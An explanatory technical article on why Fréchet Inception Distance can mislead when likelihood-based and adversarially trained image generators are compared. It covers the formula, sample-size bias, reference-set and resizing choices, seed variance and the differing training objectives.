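# Why Fréchet Inception Distance misleads when likelihood-based and adversarially trained image generators are compared, and what researchers do about it

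## Two ways to train an image generator and the score that ranks them

Researchers most often use Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to rank image generators, which are programs that produce new pictures after training on real ones. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID measures how far the numbers for the generated pictures, as a group, are from those for real pictures. A lower score is better. The calculation needs only images, so researchers apply it to every kind of generator, however it was trained.

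Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does not always agree with other tests. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) compared BigGAN-deep, which is trained against a second network that separates real from generated images, with VQ-VAE-2, which is trained to give real images high probability. BigGAN-deep had the better FID. But when they trained one classifier only on BigGAN-deep's images and another only on VQ-VAE-2's, the VQ-VAE-2 classifier recognised real photographs better. They took this as a sign that FID is a poor measure of models outside the family its inventors designed it for.

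### Models that give images a probability

A likelihood-based model assigns a probability (strictly, often a probability density) to every possible image, and training raises the probability of the real images in the training set. Researchers usually report the result with the sign reversed, as negative log-likelihood (NLL), and often divide it by the number of pixel values to get bits per dimension. As with FID, lower is better. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) points out that computing the same quantity on real images the model did not train on provides a ready-made test of whether the model has learned more than its examples.

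Autoregressive models treat an image as a sequence of values and factor its probability by the chain rule, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. A network predicts the probability of each value from the ones before it, and the product of these probabilities is the exact probability the model assigns to the image. To generate an image, the network draws one value at a time in the same order.

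A normalizing flow turns random noise into an image with an invertible network that has as many outputs as inputs. Running the network backwards on any image recovers the single noise vector z that produces it. The change-of-variables rule from probability then gives the image's density, again exactly, as the known density of z multiplied by a factor for how much the network stretches or squeezes space at that point.

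A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which turns codes back into images. The probability of an image is an integral over all the codes that could have produced it, which nobody can compute for a deep network. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The bound rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that stray from a simple, fixed distribution.

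### Models trained against a discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator G, which turns a vector of random noise z into an image, and a discriminator D, which takes a real or generated image and outputs the probability that it is real. In the original formulation, the discriminator is trained to maximize E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where x is a real image, and the generator is trained to minimize it. This moves the generator towards images that the discriminator classifies as real. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve its own loss while the other stays fixed.

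The value of this expression is not a useful measure of a generator's quality because it depends on the strength of the discriminator. A generator with a low loss may simply have a weak discriminator. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) therefore described GANs as lacking an objective function for comparing different models.

Likelihood cannot fill the gap. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, explain why. A GAN's generator usually maps a short noise vector to a much larger image, and no inverse exists. To find the density at a given image, one would have to identify the set of noise vectors whose outputs fall below that image in every coordinate, integrate the noise density over the set, and differentiate the integral once for each of the image's dimensions. For a deep network the set itself is out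 of reach. (Make the generator invertible, with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and the difficulty disappears, but then the generator is a flow.)

Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan call such models implicit because they specify a procedure for producing data but no likelihood function. We can still draw samples from them and compare these with real data. One way is to train a classifier to separate the two sets, which leads to the GAN objective. Another is to compare their moments, such as means and covariances. FID, which appeared the following year, compares the means and covariances of features taken from a classifier.

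### Where diffusion models belong

Diffusion models, which fit neither description neatly, are trained by adding a random amount of noise to a real image and having the network predict that noise. The loss is the mean squared error of the prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, derived this training from a weighted variational bound related to the one VAEs use. For that reason, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, call diffusion models "a class of likelihood-based models". But they also recount that Ho and colleagues found the simple squared error worked better in practice than the true bound, so the usual diffusion model does not train directly on the likelihood of clean images. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding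 Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, tied diffusion training more closely to likelihood by proving that all the commonly used diffusion objectives equal a weighted integral of ELBOs over different noise levels. If the weighting is monotonic, the objective is the ordinary ELBO applied to images with Gaussian noise added.

Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, classify diffusion models the other way, grouping them with GANs as implicit models, which do not return likelihood values. Both classifications are defensible, since one is based on the training objective and the other on what the trained model returns. But the meaning of a claim such as "FID is unfair to likelihood-based models" depends on which one is used. From here on, "likelihood-based" refers to autoregressive models, flows and VAEs, and diffusion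 models are named separately.

### Tokenizers and hybrid models

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, and predicting them one by one takes a lot of computation. Many systems therefore work in two stages. In the first, an autoencoder called a tokenizer learns to turn an image into a compact code and decode it back into pixels. In the second, another model learns to generate codes, which the tokenizer's decoder turns into new images. *REAR* (2025) describes this split as the common design for autoregressive image generators.

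The likelihood-based generator VQ-VAE-2, introduced in *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* (Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals, 2019), compresses a 256 × 256 image into two grids of codes, 64 × 64 and 32 × 32. The encoder produces a vector for each grid position, and the tokenizer replaces each vector with the index of the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 512, so the image becomes 5,120 whole numbers. An autoregressive model then learns the probability of these numbers. The tokenizer trains without a discriminator, using squared pixel error and terms that keep the encoder's vectors close to the codebook.

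When a code leaves some detail open, the decoder minimizes squared error by averaging the possibilities, and the average looks blurry. *High Fidelity Image Synthesis With Deep VAEs In Latent Space* (2023) gives this as the reason tokenizers need two more losses for sharp reconstructions. The first, a perceptual loss, passes the original and the reconstruction through a pretrained network and compares the features inside that network instead of the pixels. The second is an adversarial loss, in which a discriminator learns to separate real images from reconstructions and the decoder trains against it.

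In *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) trained their tokenizer, VQGAN, with both a perceptual loss and an adversarial loss. The adversarial loss comes from a discriminator that judges images patch by patch, and its weight adjusts during training so that the two losses have similar influence on the decoder's last layer. VQGAN compresses an image to a grid of only 16 × 16 codes, usually from a codebook of 1,024. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then learns the sequence of 256 codes by maximum likelihood. VQGAN's perceptual loss uses features from VGG, an image classifier. *MaskBit* (2024) notes that the code of a later system uses ResNet50, another classifier, instead.

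Esser and colleagues present the result as state of the art among autoregressive models. The second stage is autoregressive, but every pixel that FID evaluates comes from a decoder trained with a discriminator, so the system is a hybrid. Its likelihood is also computed over codes, not pixels, and Razavi and colleagues caution that such NLL values are comparable only between models that share the same encoder and decoder.

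Diffusion systems can be hybrids too. The autoencoder in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) trains with a perceptual loss and a patch-based discriminator, and the diffusion model works on the autoencoder's codes. One exception is the tokenizer in *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (2026), whose decoder is itself a diffusion model. Because models in the same family can have decoders trained in different ways, one has to check the training losses.

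### From the Inception Score to FID

GANs don't provide a likelihood, so the people who built them at first compared pictures by eye. Salimans and colleagues made this more systematic by asking paid annotators to tell generated images from real ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the annotators were wrong 21.3% of the time. But the results depended on how the task was set up, and annotators who got feedback on their mistakes became much better at spotting fakes.

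Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score as a cheaper substitute. It relies on Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. The score is higher, and therefore better, when the classifier is confident about what each generated image shows and when its predictions across all the images spread over many classes. Salimans and colleagues found that the score correlated well with human judgement, and advised computing it on about 50,000 images because part of it measures variety.

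The Inception Score doesn't use real images, and Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* to fix this. They ran the training images through Inception-v3 and kept the Inception features, the 2,048 numbers per image that the last pooling layer outputs and the classifier uses to make its prediction. They did the same for 50,000 generated images, fitted a Gaussian to each set of features, and computed the Fréchet distance between the Gaussians, which depends only on their means and covariances. A difference in means indicates that the typical generated image differs from the typical real one, while a difference in covariances indicates that generated images vary in different ways or by different amounts than real ones do.

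Heusel and colleagues tested FID on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. They damaged the photographs in increasing steps with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and scattered black and white pixels, and in a further test replaced some of them with ImageNet pictures. FID rose at every step. The Inception Score, converted to a distance, fluctuated, stayed flat or in the worst case improved as the damage grew. This is good evidence that FID responds to visible damage, but weaker evidence that it can compare different families of generators, because all the image generators they went on to score were GANs.

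FID also penalizes a lack of variety within a class, which the Inception Score misses. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) notes that a model that produces a single image per class can get a perfect Inception Score but will have a bad FID. Neither score detects copying, so a model that merely stored the training images would do perfectly on both.

FID spread beyond GANs partly because there was no alternative. Until about 2019, according to Ravuri and Vinyals, builders of likelihood-based models measured diversity by likelihood on test images and quality by looking at samples, and they avoided the GAN scores. GANs had no likelihood to report. Razavi and colleagues warn that NLL in pixel space is unreliable even for comparing two likelihood-based models of different classes. FID can be computed for all of these models. By 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol had made it their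 default for comparing diffusion models with GANs, because they considered it a measure of both fidelity (how realistic single samples are) and diversity (how much of the variety of the real data they cover), and because it was already the de facto standard. FID has since been adapted to other data, and *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) lists versions for video and protein structures.

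Papers on tokenizers use FID in two ways. Reconstruction FID, or rFID, compares real images with the tokenizer's reconstructions of real images, so it measures only the first stage. Generation FID, or gFID, is the ordinary FID of new images from the complete system. The two scores can use different sets of real images. *FeaTok* (2026), for instance, uses the ImageNet validation set for rFID and the training set for gFID. A better rFID does not guarantee a better gFID. *NativeTok* (2026) reports a tokenizer with a slightly worse rFID that led to better generation with the same autoregressive generator.

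FID is still the usual metric on ImageNet after nearly a decade, but its lowest scores are now misleading. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, computed the FID of real validation photographs against the training photographs and got 1.68. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or below. By this measure their images are more realistic than real photographs, yet people can still clearly tell the two apart.

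Suppose a results table gives a GAN an FID of 6 and an autoregressive model an FID of 9. The three-point difference may reflect better pictures or wider variety. It may also come from a decoder whose training happens to suit Inception features, or from two laboratories computing the score differently.

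## Computing FID: the formula, the sample size and the reference set

An FID calculation starts with a reference set of real images and a set of generated images, usually 50,000 of them. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) breaks the calculation into steps, and the early steps leave more room for choice than the formula at the end.

1. Shrink the real photographs to the generator's resolution, if it works at a lower one.
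2. Save both sets of images, either as PNG files, which keep every pixel value, or as JPEG files, which discard some detail.
3. Resize every image to 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3.
4. Run each image through Inception-v3 and keep its 2,048 Inception features.
5. Compute the mean and the covariance of the features, separately for the real and the generated images.
6. Put the two means and the two covariances into the formula:

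FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

Here μ₁ is the list of the 2,048 average feature values of the real images, and μ₂ is the same list for the generated images. The first term takes the difference between the two averages for each feature, squares it and adds up the results. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, tables of 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. The diagonal of each table holds the variance of every feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. √(Σ₁Σ₂) is the matrix that gives Σ₁Σ₂ when multiplied by itself, and Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. (Strictly, the result is the square of the Fréchet distance.)

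### The formula in one dimension

With a single feature, the covariance matrices shrink to two variances, σ₁² and σ₂², and the second term becomes σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁σ₂. That is a perfect square, so

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

or the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

Suppose the real data form two equal clusters, one at −1 and one at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The combined data have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 and a standard deviation of about 1.005. A model that drops the cluster at −1 and reproduces the one at +1 perfectly has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its Fréchet distance from the real data is 1² + (1.005 − 0.1)², or about 1.82.

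A second model has both clusters but makes each twice as wide as it should be, and it scores 0.0002. A third model has no clusters and draws from one broad Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.01. It scores exactly 0, the best possible score, although about 71% of its samples lie more than three cluster standard deviations from both centres, where there are almost no data. The formula therefore ranks the third model above the second, even though the second is nearly right.

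### Different images with the same mean and covariance

The same thing can happen with 2,048 features. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that for any distribution of features that varies at all, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, so the FID between the two is 0. As in the example above, the proof uses the Gaussian with that mean and covariance or, if the features are already Gaussian, a non-Gaussian distribution that matches them. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example. The real data are the five corners of a pentagon. The generated data are the centre of that pentagon and the corners of a slightly larger one, rotated so that its corners point between those of the first. No generated point coincides with a real one, but the Fréchet distance is 0.

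Jayasumana (2024) objects in *Rethinking FID* that Inception features do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so the mean and covariance that FID compares do not describe them completely.

Chen also took 512 images of random noise, each 64 × 64 pixels, and adjusted their pixels to bring the mean and covariance of their Inception features close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 held-out real photographs scored 58.6. In a second test, he used no images and directly built 2,500 feature vectors that form two artificial clusters but match the reference mean and covariance. These scored 0.003, while the features of held-out photographs scored 19.5.

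This shows that a low FID does not imply realistic images. It is weaker evidence about existing generators, because Chen's optimization directly targeted the quantities that FID measures, and a generator trained without Inception features has no obvious way to produce such pictures. The real photographs also scored as badly as 58.6 only because there were so few of them.

FID rises sharply when a model loses a large part of the data. In the toy example, the missing cluster added 1.82 to the first model's score. Vashist and colleagues tested this with real photographs in place of generated ones. A set of 50,000 photographs, 50 from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, scored 0.76. The same number of photographs scored 7.80 when they came from only 500 classes, and 35.46 when they came from 100. Uneven proportions also raised the score, to 7.72 when all the classes were present but half of the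 photographs came from a tenth of them.

### Why fewer images give a worse score

The mean of N generated images differs slightly from the mean over an unlimited number. Because the formula squares the difference between means, this error raises the score on average. In the one-dimensional example, the average increase is the model's variance divided by N, so a more varied model is penalized more. The increase is 1.01/N for a perfect copy of the data, whose variance is 1.01, and 0.01/N for the model that drops a cluster, whose variance is 0.01.

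The covariance is harder to estimate because it has about two million separate entries. With 2,048 images or fewer, the estimated matrix has zero variance in some directions. Yang and colleagues note that a reliable estimate needs far more images.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, worked out the size of the effect. They treat FID as a smooth function of averages over the generated images and expand it in the sampling error. The first-order term averages out to zero. The second-order term depends on the squared error, which doesn't average out but shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Hence, approximately,

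FID from N images = FID from unlimited images + K/N

where K depends on the generator, through the spread of its features and the curvature of the formula at that point.

Real photographs give a clean measurement of K because their true FID against the collection they came from is zero. Vashist and colleagues compared random subsets of the ImageNet training set with the full set of about 1.2 million images. Subsets of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 images scored 4.13, 1.37 and 0.85 respectively. A straight line in 1/N through the first and last of these scores has a slope K of about 41,000 and reaches 0.03 for unlimited images, close to the true value of zero. A perfect generator would therefore score about 0.85, not 0, on the usual 50,000 images.

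Enlarging a sample with duplicate images has little effect on FID. Vashist and colleagues made a set of 50,000 images from five copies each of 10,000 different photographs. Its FID was 3.47, close to that of 10,000 photographs without duplicates.

Comparing generators on the same number of images does not solve the problem, because K differs between generators, as Chong and Forsyth show. They plotted FID against 1/N for several GANs and got straight lines with very different slopes. Those GANs were trained on different datasets, so the slopes are weak evidence about generators trained on the same data. In a more direct test, they separately trained two GANs of identical design, and one had the better FID at small N while the other had the better FID at large N. They advise never comparing generators by FID at a finite number of images.

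That is stricter than many comparisons need. If K is around 41,000, the total bias at 50,000 images is about 0.8, and a 25% difference in K between two generators would shift their relative scores by about 0.2. A shift that small wouldn't change the ranking of two models with FIDs of 3 and 9, but it can change the ranking of the leading ImageNet models, which often differ by 0.2 or less. At 10,000 images, which some papers used, the same difference in K would cause a shift of about one point.

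Chong and Forsyth correct the bias by extrapolation. They generate 50,000 images, compute FID on 15 subsets of increasing size from 5,000 images upwards, fit a straight line to the scores as a function of 1/N, and read off the value where 1/N is zero. They tested this by predicting the FID of 100,000 images from 50,000, and the predictions were very close. The method worked for a VAE as well as for GANs. Extrapolation does not remove the random variation between samples. With fresh samples of 50,000 images from the same GAN, the ordinary FID varied with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.06. They reduced this slightly by spacing the input noise vectors evenly instead of drawing them at random.

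### The same models on 50,000 and 100,000 images

Two papers from 2026 score several of the same released models, Yang and colleagues using 50,000 images and Vashist and colleagues using 100,000. Both use the full ImageNet training set as the reference. In the table below, VAR-d30 is an autoregressive model that works on a tokenizer's codes. SiT-XL and JiT-H turn noise into an image over many steps, as diffusion models do, and iMF-XL and pMF-H are related models that need only one step.

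| Model | FID, 50,000 images | FID, 100,000 images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.97 | 1.63 | 0.34 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 1.65 | 0.32 |
| SiT-XL | 2.12 | 1.74 | 0.38 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 1.97 | 0.32 |

Every model scores between 0.32 and 0.38 better on the larger sample. A K of 41,000 predicts a difference of 0.41, so the number of images could account for all of the improvement. Differences in sampling settings or in how the teams prepared the reference photographs may also have contributed. Both teams ran the official checkpoints, but Vashist and colleagues averaged over three sets of samples.

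The models are in the same order in both columns, apart from a tie, but mixing scores from the two can change the ranking. pMF-H has the worst score of the five in both papers, yet its 1.97 from the second paper is better than SiT-XL's 2.12 from the first and equal to the first paper's scores for VAR-d30 and JiT-H.

### Which real images serve as the reference

On ImageNet, researchers usually compare generated images with the training set. Part of the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues measured for the validation photographs is sampling error, which affects any set of 50,000 images. But a random 50,000 images from the training set scored only 0.85, so sampling error cannot explain the whole 1.68. Overlap cannot fully explain the gap between the two scores either, since the random subset makes up only about 4% of the training set. The rest presumably comes from small differences between the training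 and validation photographs, and from any differences between the pipelines of the two papers that reported these scores.

An FID of 1.68 is therefore a useful benchmark but not a lower limit. A program that returned random training images would score about 0.85, better than real photographs from outside the training set. Generators can also score below 1.68 because their training used Inception features.

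The score a perfect model would get depends on the reference set. rFID on the validation set compares images with their own reconstructions, so a perfect tokenizer scores exactly 0 with any number of images. A perfect generator, judged on new images against the training set, would still score about 0.85. An rFID of 0.9 is therefore much further from a perfect score than a gFID of 0.9.

A small reference set adds its own sampling error. Chen compared two separate sets of real CIFAR-10 photographs of equal size. The FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000.

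### Resizing and compression

To shrink a photograph properly, a program has to average over all the pixels that each new pixel replaces, so the average must widen as the picture gets smaller. Parmar and colleagues found that the image library PIL does this correctly, while the resizing functions in the common PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of FID used a fixed, narrow average. Those functions skipped many pixels and turned fine detail such as hair into jagged artefacts, an effect known as aliasing.

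They measured the consequences on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. They shrank the photographs to 299 × 299 once with PIL and once with the PyTorch function, then computed the FID between the two versions. It should have been close to 0, since both versions show the same photographs, but it was 4.36. The TensorFlow function gave 4.34 when compared with PIL, while the FID between two different filters within PIL was only 0.64.

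The same mismatch distorts a generator's score. StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on these faces, scored 2.98 when both the real and the generated images went through PIL, but 7.45 when the generated images went through the PyTorch function instead. This can easily happen when one laboratory shares the features of its reference images and another uses different software to compute the features of its own samples.

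Using the flawed function on both the real and the generated images is better, but it still changes the score. StyleGAN2 then scored 2.75, lower than with correct resizing, and on MetFaces, a small collection of painted and sculpted faces, the score fell from 65.32 to 57.46. Parmar and colleagues conclude that aliasing makes FID less sensitive to real differences. They also show that the choice of resizing function can change which model, or which checkpoint of one model, scores best.

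The effect depends on the resolution. Many ImageNet generators produce 256 × 256 images, which the evaluation enlarges to 299 × 299. Enlarging cannot cause aliasing, but shrinking the original photographs to 256 × 256 still can. When Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on faces shrunk to that size with PIL, its FID was 6.21. Training on faces shrunk with the PyTorch function gave a better FID of 5.13, although those training pictures were worse. They suspect that the cleaner pictures contain more detail and are harder to imitate.

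Compression has effects of a similar size. Parmar and colleagues saved FFHQ faces of 256 × 256 pixels as JPEG files at quality 75, the default in PIL. People can hardly tell these from the uncompressed versions, but the FID between the two sets was 21, about seven times StyleGAN2's score. Inception features are evidently sensitive to pixel differences that people do not notice. Compression can also lower FID. On a collection of church photographs that its makers had stored as JPEG files, the same StyleGAN2 generator's score improved from 4.00 to 3.48 when its samples were saved as JPEG files too.

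Parmar and colleagues published clean-fid, a program that resizes images correctly and includes ready-made feature statistics for common datasets. It helps comparisons mainly because everyone who uses it makes the same choices.

### Training the same model twice

Even with an identical pipeline, an FID score applies to only one training run. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained a smaller version of SiT-XL on ImageNet 25 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They then generated ten sets of images from each of the 25 trained models.

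The 250 scores ran from 33.59 to 35.69. They are this high because the model is small and ran without guidance, a sampling setting that pushes each image more strongly towards its requested class. The average scores of the 25 copies had a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with only 0.14 for repeated sampling from one copy. Retraining therefore moved the score about three times as much as resampling, so error bars based only on resampling leave out the larger source of variation.

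Dufour and colleagues then varied one source of randomness at a time. The noise that training adds to the images at every step affected the scores most, followed by the model's random starting values and the order of the training images. With all three fixed, only tiny rounding differences between processors remained, and the scores hardly changed.

Larger models and longer training did not remove the variation in FID between seeds. The standard deviation stayed at roughly 1–2% of the score across four model sizes. For the largest model, the fastest run needed half as much training as the slowest to reach the same FID, so a paper that runs each method only once could report a doubling of training speed that is due entirely to the seed.

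They advise treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive, though in another passage they ask for 3–4%. Both figures can be defended, because the amount of random variation depends on how guidance is used. The difference between the scores of two separately trained models has a standard deviation √2 times that of either score. Without guidance, each score typically has a standard deviation of 1.3%, so chance alone will produce a gap of more than 3.6% about one time in twenty. When they tuned the guidance separately for every run, the standard deviation halved to 0.67%, which lowers the corresponding gap to 1.9%. For two models with an FID near 2, these thresholds are gaps of 0.04 to 0.07.

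These measurements all come from one dataset and one family of models, which is closely related to diffusion models. GANs and autoregressive models may not vary by the same 1–2%, so a comparison between two families needs the variation measured for both.

### Settings that must match

Before the difference between two FID scores can say anything about the models, the two calculations have to agree on:

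- the reference set, including whether it holds training or validation images, and how many;
- the resolution and cropping of the reference images, and the function that shrank them;
- the number of generated images, with no duplicates to make up the number;
- the share of each class among the generated images;
- the function that resizes images to 299 × 299, which must also be the same for real and generated images;
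- the file format and, for JPEG files, the quality setting;
- the copy of Inception-v3 and the program that computes the features.

Models can be compared at different guidance strengths, because the best strength differs from model to model, but a paper has to report the strengths used. In Dufour and colleagues' experiment, tuning guidance lowered the average score of the same 25 copies from 34.7 to 7.4.

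Papers often leave out some of these settings, and then the only safe course is to score the models again. For their comparison, Yang and colleagues drew 50,000 new images from every released model and ran them all through one pipeline. They warn that their results may differ slightly from the published ones.

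## What each kind of training rewards and how much of it FID sees

Even when two FID calculations use the same settings, the models may have learned to do different things. A likelihood-based model is trained to assign high probability to real images, and its loss doesn't depend on the images it generates. A GAN's generator learns only from the discriminator's output for the images it generates. FID also depends on generated images, so it measures something closer to what a GAN is trained for.

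### Forward KL and coverage

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far a model's distribution q lies from the distribution p of real images:

KL(p‖q) = average over real images x of [log p(x) − log q(x)]

Because log p(x) does not depend on the model, minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the average log-likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) extends this equivalence to diffusion models.

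This is the forward KL, because the average is over real images. If q(x) is almost zero for a real image, −log q(x) is enormous, so the model has to give some probability to everything in the data. Giving probability to bad images raises the loss much less, because the average doesn't include them and the loss rises only through the probability they take away from real images.

The reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages log q(x) − log p(x) over generated images rather than real ones. It becomes very large when a model produces images that never occur in reality, but stays small when the model leaves out some kinds of real image. Computing it requires p, which nobody knows for photographs. The original GAN objective relates to a third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is the average of the KL divergences from p and q to an equal mixture of the two. It cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69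 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

The earlier example with two clusters, at −1 and +1, shows how far these measures disagree:

| Model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, the other missing | 99.3 | 0.69 | 1.82 |
| Both clusters, twice as wide | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.0002 |
| One broad Gaussian, no clusters | 1.61 | 18.2 | 0 |

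A different model scores best in each column. The model that misses a cluster scores very badly under the forward KL but best under the reverse KL. Its JSD is 0.22, about a third of the maximum. The Fréchet distance also ranks it last by a wide margin, so GANs' good FID scores cannot come from a reward for missing modes.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, ran a similar comparison by fitting a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of several Gaussians. Minimizing the forward KL spread the Gaussian over all the data and the empty space in between, while minimizing the JSD placed it on one mode and ignored the rest. They note that, given unlimited data, a model flexible enough to match the data exactly would be best under every measure, so the choice of measure matters only to the extent that the model falls short of an exact match.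 They also note that the loss a GAN minimizes in practice can be very different from the JSD.

### How 4.61 nats can ruin an FID

Theis and colleagues also show how little a likelihood can reveal about samples. Take a model p with an excellent likelihood and a useless model q that produces white noise, and combine them so that each sample comes from p with probability 1% and from q with probability 99%. For any real image x,

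log[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ log p(x) − log 100

so the mixture loses at most ln 100 = 4.61 nats, or 6.64 bits, per image. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, which makes the loss 0.002 bits per dimension. Papers usually report two decimals, so the change would often not appear in a results table at all. The log-likelihoods of different models on images of this size can differ by thousands of nats.

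The mixture's FID is terrible because its average features are 1% those of the good model and 99% those of noise. If the good model's average matches the real one, the difference in means is 99% of what pure noise would give. The first term of the FID formula is the square of this difference, so it is about 98% of its value for pure noise.

Likelihood is still a good measure for some purposes. When the mixture is used to fill in the missing part of a photograph, the visible part is far more probable under p than under q, so the result comes almost entirely from p. Theis and colleagues make the same argument for classification and denoising. The mixture is useless only for generating images from scratch, which is what FID tests.

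The converse failure is a model that only reproduces memorized training images. Its FID is near-perfect, but it gives any new image a probability of zero, so its held-out NLL is infinite. Adding a little noise around each stored image makes the NLL finite but still very high. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a new photograph differs from the nearest stored one by 30 grey levels at a typical pixel. The NLL is then about 30²/2 = 450 nats, or 650 bits, per pixel value, compared with 8 bits for guessing uniformly among the 256 possible values.

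The two constructions can also be combined in a mixture of 1% good likelihood model and 99% stored training images. This mixture produces convincing pictures nearly all the time and again loses at most 4.61 nats of log-likelihood. In principle, then, anyone with a good likelihood model can get a near-perfect FID without a noticeable drop in likelihood.

Nobody trains such mixtures deliberately, and likelihood and sample quality sometimes improve together. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with better likelihoods also fooled human observers more often. But the images were small patches, and every model in the experiment minimized the KL divergence. The researchers suspect the correlation could vanish among models with different objectives.

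A milder version of the problem is getting the proportions of the modes wrong. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) repeats a point from Theis and colleagues that a model can get these proportions completely wrong and still have a high likelihood. If two kinds of image are equally common and a model produces one of them 99% of the time, the average loss is only 1.6 nats per image. Forward KL guarantees less coverage than its reputation suggests, because it forbids leaving out a kind of image altogether but barely penalizes making it far too rare. FID does respond to wrong proportions, as the ImageNet tests by Vashist and colleagues showed.

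### Blur, derailed sampling, pixel noise and lost variety

Squared error strongly favours blur, as an edge between two surfaces shows. Suppose a code specifies that a dark wall meets a bright sky, but not whether the edge lies at column 10 or column 14. The pixels in between are either all dark (0) or all bright (1), with equal probability. If the decoder makes them grey (0.5), the squared error is 0.25 at each pixel, wherever the edge is. If it draws a sharp edge at one of the two columns, the error at each pixel is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5, twice the error of the grey version.

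A discriminator has the opposite effect. No real image in this example contains the grey band, so the discriminator can easily learn to reject it, but it would accept either sharp edge. Adversarial training therefore pushes the decoder to produce one of the sharp edges, even though it will be the wrong one half the time.

The blur comes from using squared error, not from maximum likelihood itself. Squared error corresponds to a likelihood in which every pixel, given the code, varies independently of its neighbours. An autoregressive model doesn't assume this, so it can assign 50% probability each to "dark" and "bright" at the first uncertain pixel, draw one, and generate the following pixels to match. FID rises with blur, as the CelebA tests showed.

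Autoregressive models have a different weakness. They learn to predict each value from the real values before it, but when sampling they have only their own earlier output. If a model is perfect except that it gives 1% of the probability at every step to values that do not fit, its likelihood worsens by −log₂ 0.99, or 0.0145 bits per dimension. A generated image of 3,072 values will contain about 31 misfits, and the model must predict everything after each one from a kind of context it never saw in training. Likelihood is computed on real images, so it does not measure how the model continues after a misfit. FID does detect the damage when it spoils the objects or textures that Inception features respond to.

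Flows and other models with a likelihood over pixels also have to predict detail that nobody notices. A bit that decides whether a pixel has the value 118 or 119 counts as much towards the likelihood as a bit that decides between a nose and a background. An invertible network cannot discard this detail either. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which training on 5-bit images, with 32 levels per colour instead of 256, produced better-looking images. This suggests that fine detail had been taking up capacity that the model needed for larger structure.

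Capacity used this way does not improve FID if it leaves the shapes worse. An otherwise good model may also score worse than a viewer would expect if it leaves faint noise in its images. *Quality Evaluation of GANs Using Cross Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) found that Gaussian noise too weak to change the images' appearance much caused disproportionately large changes in FID, particularly on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of photographed house numbers.

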